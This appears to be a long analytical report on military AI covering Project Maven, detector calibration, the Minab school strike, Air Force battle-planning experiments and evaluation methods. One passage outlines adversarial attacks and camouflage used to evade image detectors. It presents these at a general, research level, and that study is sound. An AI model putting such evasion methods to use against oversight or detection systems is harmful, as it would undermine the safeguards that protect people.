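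A missile's outline and shadow look different from the side than from above, so a change of angle could easily cause such a drop. But the sensor and the number of missiles changed too, so the test doesn't show how much of the drop came from the angle alone. Because Simpson gave no sample size, the 25% is also only a rough figure.

A neural network can be confident about an unfamiliar image because of how it usually calculates confidence. The network gives each possible label $k$ a raw score $z_k$ and converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1:

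$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a classifier has two labels, "missile" and "no missile", and the score for "missile" is 2.2 points higher, its confidence in "missile" is 90%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, not how closely the image resembles the training data, so an unfamiliar image can produce the same confidence as a familiar one.

Simpson found the program's confidence more worrying than its low accuracy. Suppose a unit gives detections above 80% confidence a quick look and sends the rest to an analyst for a careful check. If a program is right 25% of the time and reports 25% confidence, every detection goes to the analyst, which wastes the analyst's time but means the errors get a careful check. If it reports 90% confidence instead, every detection gets only a quick look, even though 75 of every 100 are wrong.

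False confidence can also outweigh good evidence from elsewhere. Suppose a second, independent sensor produces a reading that is four times as likely if there is no missile as if there is one. By Bayes' rule, the unit should divide the odds of a missile by four. Starting from the program's 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, the result is

$$\frac{9}{4} = 2.25, \qquad \frac{2.25}{1+2.25} \approx 69\%$$

If the calculation starts from the true 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, the second sensor's reading lowers the odds to 1 to 12, or about 8%. The second sensor was right in both cases, but the first calculation still makes a missile look likely. This matters for any product that merges many sources, such as the Maven Smart System. Engineers call agreement between confidence and accuracy *calibration*, and they have to test it in the new conditions too.

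Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such programs. More data would help, but militaries have few pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from unusual angles. Developers can fill the gaps with artificial images, but these help only if they resemble what the sensor will record.

### Hiding from a detector

People, unlike snow and jungle, change their behaviour in response to a detector. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a DARPA project whose engineers spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around. The engineers then challenged eight Marines to reach the detector without setting it off, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree.

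A human guard would surely have noticed a cardboard box moving across open ground. The detector had apparently learned what walking people look like, a shortcut of the kind described in the first section. This was a single test of a prototype, and the developers could have added somersaults and boxes to the training data. But the Marines needed no knowledge of the software to evade it, and they could presumably have found new ways to evade a retrained version.

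Researchers have studied a more technical kind of deception, the *adversarial attack*. An attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$ that makes the detector's error as large as possible:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \leq \varepsilon} \ell(f(x+\delta),y)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change, so a person may not notice it. Like KataGo's adversary, the attacker searches for the worst case.

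Such attacks can be very effective on a computer, where the attacker controls every pixel. On a battlefield, the attacker has to print or paint the pattern on a vehicle, and it must work from many distances and angles and in changing light. RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concluded that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a risk to the American military than academic work implies. Attackers need a lot of information about the detector, and cheaper methods usually work as well or better.

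RAND's conclusion is reassuring only about printed patterns, because the cheaper methods of deception include ordinary camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets, because they are all camouflaged. Combining different sensors can make hiding harder, since paint that fools a camera may not fool a radar.

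### What detectors find that analysts miss

Supporters of Maven argue that a detector doesn't have to beat a trained soldier to be useful. According to Kraus, during a live American raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected a person hiding in the bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Much drone footage had also previously gone unwatched, so even an imperfect detector could screen footage that no person would have reviewed.

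A detector can also add to what soldiers find, even if it is worse than they are. Suppose soldiers identify 84% of the tanks in a set of images and the detector identifies 60%. If their misses are independent, at least one of them will identify

$$1 - 0.16 \times 0.40 \approx 94\%$$

The soldiers' and the detector's misses won't be fully independent, because good camouflage can fool both. In the worst case, the detector finds only tanks that the soldiers already found, and the share of tanks found stays at 84%. The detector also adds false alarms, which the soldiers have to reject.

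Some supporters say that AI would prevent accidental killings. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul that did not use Maven killed 10 civilians. One member of the Maven team wrote that those civilians would have lived if opposition at Google, an early contractor, had not delayed the project. Another told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The first claim may be true, but there is no way to check it. The second, at least for identifying objects, conflicts with the accuracy reported in 2024, which was 60% for Maven and 84% for humans.

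An image-recognition system can also identify an object correctly without showing who is there. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor called Barakat later said that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The American military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat's account is true, the strike was a mistake even though Maven correctly detected a vehicle, because the detection did not show whether the people inside were fighters.

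### The speed of the war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the largest test of these systems so far. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 7,800 by late March. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article that cites Reuters, puts the later total at 13,500 strikes, almost all with support from Maven.

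The 86 seconds doesn't measure how long anyone had to check a target, because planners had chosen many targets beforehand and many people worked in parallel. But *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that officials said Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. If 1% of targets are mistakes, a force that goes from hitting 100 targets a day to 1,000 goes from one mistake a day to ten. To keep making only one, it has to cut its error rate to 0.1%.

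Critics doubt that human review can keep up. One officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Analysts at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warn that people who are supposed to verify targets independently may come to defer too readily to the software, according to Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say*. Jack Shanahan, Maven's founding director, also sees a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

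An officer who accepts many suggestions in a row may be careless, or the suggestions may be right. Testers can check by inserting known errors and counting how many of them officers catch. The Pentagon has not published results of such a test for Maven.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound.

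The change of use was easy to see. Satellite images show that a wall was built between the school and the base from 2013 to 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. The school also had its own website. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when planners entered the site into Maven with other possible targets.

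Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, who said the compound would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. On this account, the mistake was in the database before any software ranked the site, and reviewers without older images for comparison had little reason to doubt the entry.

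Albergotti also argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because an internet search or a closer look at the images could have revealed the school. A program could have made those checks, but Maven was already in use, and the school was still on the list of recommended targets for the first day.

The other account comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. They agreed that the intelligence was out of date, but said that some Central Command staff had also relied too much on Maven. The officials did not know why those staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. They also blamed both the rush to prepare an overwhelming first assault and deep cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian harm.

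Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the function had already detected some anomalies. The addition suggests that in February Maven had either no such check or a weaker one.

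The two accounts are mostly compatible. The public evidence points to an old database entry rather than a detector that mistook a school for a naval base. A perfect image detector would have reported a building at those coordinates. But if staff believed the software was checking the age of the intelligence, they had less reason to check it themselves. In that case, the database entry had much the same effect as the Air Force program's 90% confidence, because it was wrong and nothing marked it as uncertain. Without Maven the entry would still have been wrong, though slower planning might have given someone time to notice.

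Official inquiries have established who was probably responsible for the school strike, but have given the public less information about why it happened. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that by early March an initial American inquiry had found that US forces were likely responsible. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. It also found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, a finding that is not legally binding. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

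By September, the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months. Officials intended to hold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November the Pentagon had still not given a cause, according to 72news.ru (2026), which cites The Atlantic. The claim that staff relied too much on Maven therefore rests on anonymous officials. It is plausible, and these officials were directly involved in the investigation, but outsiders cannot yet check how much weight the report gives it.

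### Civilian deaths before and after Maven

In November 2026, Shabibi published an analysis of Somalia with Airwars, which records civilian harm, and the American news outlet The Intercept. It compares the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's summary gives the main figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
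| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |

Deaths rose mostly because there were more strikes. The strikes also became somewhat deadlier on average, but the evidence for this is weak. Airwars recorded civilian deaths or injuries in about 1 in 7 strikes before Maven and in more than 1 in 5 after. If those shares correspond to 9 of 64 strikes and 32 of 153, a difference at least that large would arise about a quarter of the time if the underlying risk had not changed.

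The larger problem is that the analysis has no comparison group, and the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened the requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed in strikes there, and it let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the risk of each one, even without AI.

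December 2017 may also be the wrong dividing line. According to Kraus, the special operations forces in Somalia at first found Maven's software useless and disconnected it. The software cannot have caused deaths in strikes made while it was disconnected, and the public record does not show how many of the 153 strikes those were.

The analysis therefore can't show that Maven caused the deaths, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. But it doesn't rule out a link either, because one of the project's aims was to find more targets faster. The detectors may have contributed to the rise in strikes even if each strike was as careful as before. Shabibi reasonably finds no evidence that AI reduced harm, since supporters have not produced any figures showing this for Somalia.

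To separate these causes, researchers would need to know which strikes used a detector, and the Pentagon rarely discloses this. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, did say that computer vision had helped identify the more than 85 targets struck in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. According to Airwars, this was the first time the military had publicly said so about individual strikes. *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that the military acknowledged later that year that the strikes had "more likely than not" caused two civilian deaths. That does not establish whether a detector picked out the place where they died. Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, argues in The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in any of its strikes.

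## Battle plans written by AI

A *course of action* is a military plan that says which forces do what, when and with which weapons. In 2025 and 2026 the US Air Force ran experiments to see whether AI tools could help officers write such plans faster. The tools were much faster than people. It is harder to tell whether their plans were better, because there is no correct battle plan to compare them with.

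### Why planning is more open than detection

When an image detector labels something a tank, someone can look at the object and check whether the label is right. A battle plan is harder to check because a planning problem may have dozens of acceptable answers. After a battle, officers know how one plan turned out but not how the others would have done, and a good plan can still fail through bad luck.

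Some parts of planning are more closed. To match weapons to targets, a program can score each possible assignment by the total value of the targets it should destroy on average:

$$\sum_{j} V_j\left[1-\prod_{i}(1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}\right]$$

Here $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the chance that weapon $i$ destroys it, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if the plan sends weapon $i$ against target $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose there is one target and time for one shot. In clear weather an infrared-guided missile has an 80% chance of destroying the target and a radar-guided one has a 60% chance, so the program picks the infrared missile. Thick cloud might cut the infrared missile's chance to 10%. A program with no weather data would still pick it, because it would be the best choice if the 80% figure still held.

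The values $V_j$ are a different kind of problem, because somebody has to decide how many radar stations a bridge is worth. The enemy can also change the probabilities, so how good a plan is depends partly on what the enemy expects. Suppose a bomber can approach from the north or the south, and the enemy has one mobile missile battery. If the program always prefers the northern route, an enemy who works this out will put the battery there. The northern route may be shorter, but choosing a route at random would halve the chance of meeting the battery.

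### Ten plans in eight seconds

The Air Force calls its experiments DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the first, in 2025, company and Air Force programmers spent two weeks building tools that staff officers then tried, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The Air Force said the tools sped up decision-making sevenfold without adding mistakes.

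DASH-2, in the summer of 2025, focused on choosing the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. Six companies and a software team from the Air Force's own battle laboratory near Las Vegas watched crews do the job unaided, then built tools to help them, again in two weeks. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that this was 400 times as many plans per minute.

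But General Claude said that some of the plans were not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that used an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud. Such errors are harder to catch than absurd ones, because the plan looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know the weapon well.

Henley's Air Force press article, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, gave a more positive account, describing the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both accounts could be true if people also made many mistakes, and in the next experiment fewer than half of the human plans were viable. Henley also reported that one change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That is encouraging, but a correction is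 easy to find after seeing the errors, and only a test on new problems could show whether this one works.

The speed figures also leave out the time people need to check the plans. If an officer takes two minutes to check each plan for subtle errors, checking ten takes 20 minutes, longer than people took to write three. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Nobody could read most of those, so how a tool ranks its plans matters more than how many it produces.

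General Claude blamed the two-week schedule for the missing factors and expected developers to add them if they had more time. This is plausible for cloud cover, which is easy to add once someone notices it is missing, but less so for factors no one has thought of yet.

### 97% against 48%

For DASH-3 in September 2025, six companies and the battle laboratory's team built tools to write fuller courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The problems included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy vessel.

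Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the AI tools produced plans in less than a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. The organisers saw no hallucinations (outputs that a model invents).

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gives several reasons why the 48% is a low baseline. The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants also had to use unclassified imitations of the networks and data they knew. An experienced staff with the right specialists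 would probably have done better.

The comparison was fair in one respect, since people and tools received the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents. The people often forgot or misremembered details, but the best tools didn't, which is an advantage in war because unfamiliar problems arise at short notice.

The 97%, by contrast, is the best tool's score. Its developers had standardised all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form their software could use. The time for writing a plan presumably excludes that work, which somebody would have to repeat for each new operation.

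Picking the best of several tools also inflates the score. If all seven tools had an 80% chance of producing a viable plan and each wrote 30 plans, the best score would average about 89% through luck alone. Luck of this size can't explain a gap of 49 points, and the winner must have written at least 29 plans for its score to round to 97%. But a buyer needs to know how the other six tools did, and the Air Force published only the winner's score. It compared the best tool with people in general instead of comparing the two groups' averages.

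The bigger gap in the evidence is that the official article doesn't define "viable" or list the criteria for it, though the tools took account of risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. The Air Force evaluated the plans itself, and outsiders can't rule out bias in either direction without knowing whether the judges could tell which plans came from a machine.

The simulation also lacked weather, though organisers added some of its effects by hand, such as closed airfields and delays. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of whether developers had fixed the kind of mistake that General Claude described. Ohlund's 97% doesn't refute his caution, because the two concern different tasks.

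Ohlund was more cautious in the interview than in the press article. He said none of the company tools was ready for operational use. Writing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing a plan that forces can carry out. One participant, First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point.

### The 2026 experiments

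In May 2026 the Air Force joined three of these steps in an experiment it called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second ranked the weapons or other capabilities for doing it, and a third added the supporting forces and timing. Six companies and the battle laboratory's team again built the tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

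Joining tools together can multiply their errors. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. Even at 97% per step, a chain of 13 would be right only about two-thirds of the time:

$$0.97^{13} \approx 0.67$$

A real process could do better than this if people catch errors between steps, or worse if each tool treats the previous one's output as fact.

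Henley reports in *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* that airmen and members of the Space Force judged the tools' reasoning while the developers sat directly behind them. This is a good way to improve software quickly but a weaker way to measure it, because the judges had helped to shape the tools.

One participant, Captain Adam Sochia, said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice. The Air Force gave no viability figures. Ohlund said data analysis was continuing and "initial trends" matched the earlier successes, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

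A further DASH followed in July. U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) describes tools that recommended actions against targets and wrote courses of action. Veteran operators at the battle laboratory designed the scenarios, which included changes to the rules of engagement during play. In the same article, Henley reports Ohlund's statement that the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems are more realistic but harder to score, and the article gives no performance figures.

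### A test for decision aids

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) offers commanders a way to judge AI decision aids before relying on them. The title refers to King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack the Persians. The oracle replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. Croesus attacked and lost his own empire.

Their test covers scope, data and human-machine interaction. Scope means how clearly people have defined what the system should and shouldn't do. Data means whether the information behind the system supports its conclusions. Interaction means how people understand the system's output and how well they perform with it. The DASH-2 task, matching weapons to targets, is a useful case for trying the test.

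The task does fairly well on scope, because the tools had one function and planners supplied the target. The main danger is a change of context, such as when a tool that works in clear weather is used in cloud. A tool that also tried to predict how the enemy would respond would do much worse. Probasco and colleagues note that even weather, which follows known physical laws and is measured extensively, can be predicted reliably only about a week ahead. An enemy's choices follow no such laws, and some uncertainty about them would remain no matter how much data the tool had.

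The data available for battle planning varies in reliability. Armed forces can test a missile's range and its effect on a type of target. They know much less about where the enemy's forces are, because the enemy hides them and may plant false signs. Information about friendly forces can be wrong too, for example when a unit has poor communications and can't report its position. Moving a tool from an unclassified laboratory to classified networks would also change its inputs, so the Air Force would have to test it again.

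The weakest point is the interaction between officers and the software. A ranked list of weapons doesn't show an officer that the program ignored the weather. Probasco and colleagues recommend stating what a figure is based on. For example, they would replace "there is a 90% chance of an uprising" with a statement that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs. Similarly, a weapons tool could display "80% in clear weather, no weather data" instead of "best weapon". Officers would still tend to defer to the software, so the researchers also want commanders to train officers and test their competence.

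By this test, weapon matching is a reasonable job for an AI tool if officers can see what the tool left out. But the test produces no score, and two commanders could apply it to the same tool and disagree. It is more useful for finding questions to ask suppliers than for choosing between them.

Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle-management programmes, similarly argued for narrow uses. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*) that operators can check the AI's work on such tasks because they have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like.

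### Where older methods still win

Before using AI for a narrow planning task, a commander should also ask whether ordinary optimisation would do it better. The RAND report *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on a common Air Force problem, planning a route for a group of aircraft through enemy air defences. The AI was trained by reinforcement learning, like the dogfighting programs. It typically did worse than optimisation, which mathematicians developed for this kind of well-defined problem.

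The AI had an advantage when the problem changed. An optimised route solves a fixed problem, so planners have to optimise again if a new missile battery appears. A trained network can suggest a new route in seconds. Scholl and colleagues recommend using the network to react quickly, which gives people time to work out a better plan by their usual methods.

An earlier RAND study, Zhang, Xu and colleagues, in *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, warned that the choice of reward can change a planning program's behaviour drastically and unexpectedly. A small invented example shows how. Suppose a program earns 10 points for hitting the target and loses 3 for losing the aircraft. A direct route has a 90% chance of a hit and a 50% chance of a loss, and a safer route has a 70% chance of a hit and a 5% chance of a loss. Their average scores are

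$$0.9\times 10 - 0.5\times 3 = 7.5, \qquad 0.7\times 10 - 0.05\times 3 = 6.85$$

The program chooses the direct route and loses half its aircraft. If the penalty for a loss is 10 points, the direct route scores 4 and the safer route scores 6.5, so the program chooses the safer route, even though nothing about the aircraft or the enemy has changed. A commander who has never seen the reward doesn't know which penalty the developers chose.

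### Delivering weapons like parcels

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) look for military jobs where AI could save a lot of work without choosing what to attack. Their paper, *Beyond Targeting*, is from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They start with Project Maven, which has sped up Army targeting and could therefore leave artillery units short of ammunition.

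Supplying those units means tracking stocks, planned attacks, lorries, crews and safe roads. Units now report their stocks on forms that are often incomplete or inaccurate, and planners coordinate by voice, email and chat. A shared system could keep a draft ammunition order up to date and calculate delivery routes, and a person would approve both.

Their second case is the air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process American commanders use to plan a day of air missions. The table gives their judgement of the four stages where AI might help.

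| Stage | What planners do | Role for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Target list | Choose and rank targets | Keep one current list for everyone |
| Weapon choice | Match weapons and aircraft to each target | Gather the information, but leave the choice to people |
| Scheduling | Allocate aircraft, crews and tankers | Ideally suited |
| Orders | Write out call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times | Well suited |

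Even clerical work in the first stage can affect who gets killed. Planners often keep separate copies of the target list in spreadsheets and slides. If one planner moves a building to the no-strike list, another may still be working from an old copy. A shared list would help with that, but it wouldn't correct an entry that is wrong in every copy, as the entry for the school in Minab apparently was.

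Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think AI tools are unlikely to choose weapons reliably. This appears to conflict with DASH-2, where the tools did something very similar. The difference may be partly in the task, since planners in the full process must also decide how much destruction they want and estimate the harm to civilians. But some plans in DASH-2 had subtle errors, so its results give no strong reason to reject their view.

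They are more confident about scheduling because delivery companies such as FedEx and UPS already use algorithms for a similar problem. They estimate that AI could cut this stage from 12–18 hours to a few hours. The comparison works well for matching tankers to aircraft, but less well for the danger along the way, because delivery companies don't face an enemy trying to destroy their vehicles.

The proposed systems don't exist yet, so the savings are untested estimates. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect data to be a bigger obstacle than software, because much of the information is in slides and spreadsheets that individual units design for themselves. They also warn that commanders may respond to faster tools by cutting the time and staff available for judgement, even for steps that AI hasn't made easier.

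### Whether broader models remove the limits

The DASH developers built tools for particular steps, though Ohlund's comments on hallucinations suggest that some contained language models. A general-purpose model might avoid some of a narrow tool's mistakes. Its training data probably mentions many times that infrared sensors work poorly through cloud, so it could raise the issue even if no programmer had listed weather as a factor.

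There is strong evidence that such models can now handle long and unfamiliar tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. The figure was about an hour in March 2025.

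Forecasting is closer to what a commander needs, because it concerns events that haven't happened yet. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a separate comparison that summer, in which ten professional forecasters scored only 0.26 points per question higher than the ten best bots, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

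These results count against the idea that language models can only repeat familiar patterns. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) defend a version of that idea in *AI Command and Staff*. They argue that war requires leaps of reasoning about unprecedented situations, and that generative AI can't make these leaps because it works from past data. Their main evidence comes from exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025, which used a planning assistant based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

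In one exercise, students had to propose a response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor the assistant brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought was important. This is weak evidence of a limit specific to machines, because the students missed it too and the scenario didn't mention it. A newer model might do better, and rerunning the exercise with one could test this.

In the other, more worrying exercise, a team of staff officers asked the assistant for a plan, and its first suggestion ignored limits on resources. The team took half an hour to notice. Even then, one member deferred to the assistant, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and there was no comparison team without the assistant. A more accurate model wouldn't necessarily prevent such lapses, because its users might check it less carefully.

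People may also use these models where they are least able to check the answers. At the Marine Corps' Command and Staff College, students were more likely to use a language model outside their areas of expertise, according to War on the Rocks. That is sensible for learning something quickly, but it means the reader often can't recognise a subtle error.

Other trials have been more favourable. *Snow Globe Multi Player AI System* (2025), an article on the CIA's website, describes a wargame that paired six people with AI agents, each with its own simulated temperament. Its preliminary findings supported using conversational AI to help intelligence officers, which is a different aim from writing a plan that works against a real enemy.

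In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025), two RAND gaming specialists consider AI fairly safe for well-studied questions, where other methods can check the results, and riskier for questions that nobody understands well. They are especially wary of using AI to play the enemy, because a human expert's picture of an enemy leader is already imperfect and a machine's imitation may add more error. Players may learn how people interact with software instead of how the enemy would behave.

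Their general view of language models is now somewhat dated, but the distinction still holds. METR's longest time horizons come from tasks with checkable answers, and every question in a forecasting contest eventually has a checkable answer too. METR also found progress on tasks that are hard to score, so the boundary isn't fixed. But a 50% success rate is much more useful when a test can identify the failures. A programmer can run faulty code, read the error and try again, while a commander may get only one attempt.

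### Which parts of a plan someone can check

Much of a battle plan can be checked before anyone carries it out. A simple program can test whether each aircraft has enough fuel, whether two missions need the same tanker and whether a target is on the no-strike list. Such a program could have caught the resource error at the War College if someone had entered the limits. General-purpose models could do much of the planning, with ordinary software checking the result.

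A plan can pass these checks and still be unwise. In Go, a computer can easily tell whether a move is legal, but most legal moves are bad. "Viable" in the DASH experiments may likewise be closer to "legal" than to "good". Choosing between ten viable plans still requires judgements about what the enemy will do, how much risk to accept and whether the objective is worth the likely deaths. A broader model may give better advice on all of these, although it can't look up the answers.

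There are also few public tests of how good that advice is. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* reports that the number of studies of language-model benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. Only about 2% concerned defence, and most of those were about cyberattacks or biological threats. The count comes from a search of a public archive, so it misses classified tests. Its writers, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan, were also proposing their own defence benchmarks. Still, their main point is convincing, because a commander can't tell from a high score on exam questions or programming problems how a model handles deception or a change in political aims.

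Jensen and Atalan want the Pentagon to run *uplift studies*, which compare how people do the same task with and without AI. Such a study could show whether a tool helps, even if nobody can define the perfect plan, as long as experts can agree which of two plans is better. DASH-2 did compare the speed, quantity and quality of crews' work with and without the tools. But the figures the Air Force released mostly measure the software's output and don't show how much better the crews' final choices were.

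## Test methods that show where a system can be trusted

Comparing how people perform with and without a tool can show whether it helps on average. A buyer also needs to know under what conditions it stops helping, which a single accuracy figure can't show. Better methods exist, but most need labelled examples from the relevant conditions, which are often hard to get.

### Scoring each condition separately

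The simplest method is to sort the test cases by condition and score each group, or *slice*, separately. The developers of the vehicle detector in the first section would report 95% in the desert and 40% in snow instead of 89.5% overall. A buyer who knew the local weather could then estimate how accurate the detector would be there.

Slices are smaller than the whole test set, so their scores are less certain. For accuracy $a$ on $n$ images, the 95% margin of error is about

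$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If a system scores 40% on 100 snow images, the margin of error is about 10 points, so its true score could be anywhere from 30% to 50%. Halving that margin takes 400 images. Under the $3/n$ rule used for driverless cars, testers would need 3,000 snow images without a single mistake to show an error rate below 0.1%.

Reporting the worst slice is sensible, but luck affects which slice that is. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time in each of 20 slices, and testers use 100 images for each. The lowest of the 20 scores will average about 73%. Testers should therefore check the worst slice again on new images before concluding that the system does worse there.

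The number of slices also grows quickly. Five kinds of weather, four kinds of terrain, three sensors, and day or night make 120 combinations, which require 12,000 images at 100 each. Somebody also has to think of each slice, and few people would have made one for tanks without turrets before the war in Ukraine.

A system that scores well even on its worst group may not do so on new data. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines data pooled from several sources, where the relation between source and outcome changes after training. A model's worst-group accuracy on familiar data poorly predicted its worst-group accuracy after the change. The size of the change was a much better predictor, but a buyer has to know or estimate it.

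### Withholding a site, a period or a condition

To find out how well a system works at a new hospital, developers can leave one hospital out of the training data and test on it, then repeat this for each hospital. Unlike a random split, this keeps the peculiarities of the withheld hospital out of training. The same procedure works for years, cameras or types of weather.

The number of sites matters more than the number of cases. If the next site is no more likely than any of the tested ones to be the hardest, the chance that it is worse than all $k$ of them is

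$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Epic developed its first sepsis model on data from three health organisations. Even if it had tested the model on each organisation after training on the other two, and got three good results, the model would still have had a 25% chance of doing worse at a fourth organisation than at any of those three. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 organisations, however many patients each one has.

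Training a system without a certain condition, then testing it on that condition, can reveal limits that ordinary scores don't show, as Sun and colleagues showed by removing strong storms from FourCastNet's training data. But each condition requires another round of training, so the method is expensive for large models, and a buyer who can't retrain the product can't use it. The system tested also differs slightly from the one on sale, which developers usually train on all their data.

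### Checking confidence in new conditions

To measure calibration, testers group a system's answers by stated confidence, then compare the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\left|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of those answers that were right, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. The Air Force's missile program was off by about 65 percentage points.

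A good calibration result can be misleading if testers pool results from different conditions. Suppose the vehicle detector assigns 90% confidence to every image. On the developers' mix it is right 89.5% of the time, so its calibration error is only 0.5 points. In snow alone it is right 40% of the time, so the error is 50 points. A well-calibrated system can also be useless for sorting good answers from bad ones, as it is here, because the detector gives every image the same confidence.

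### Letting the system decline to answer

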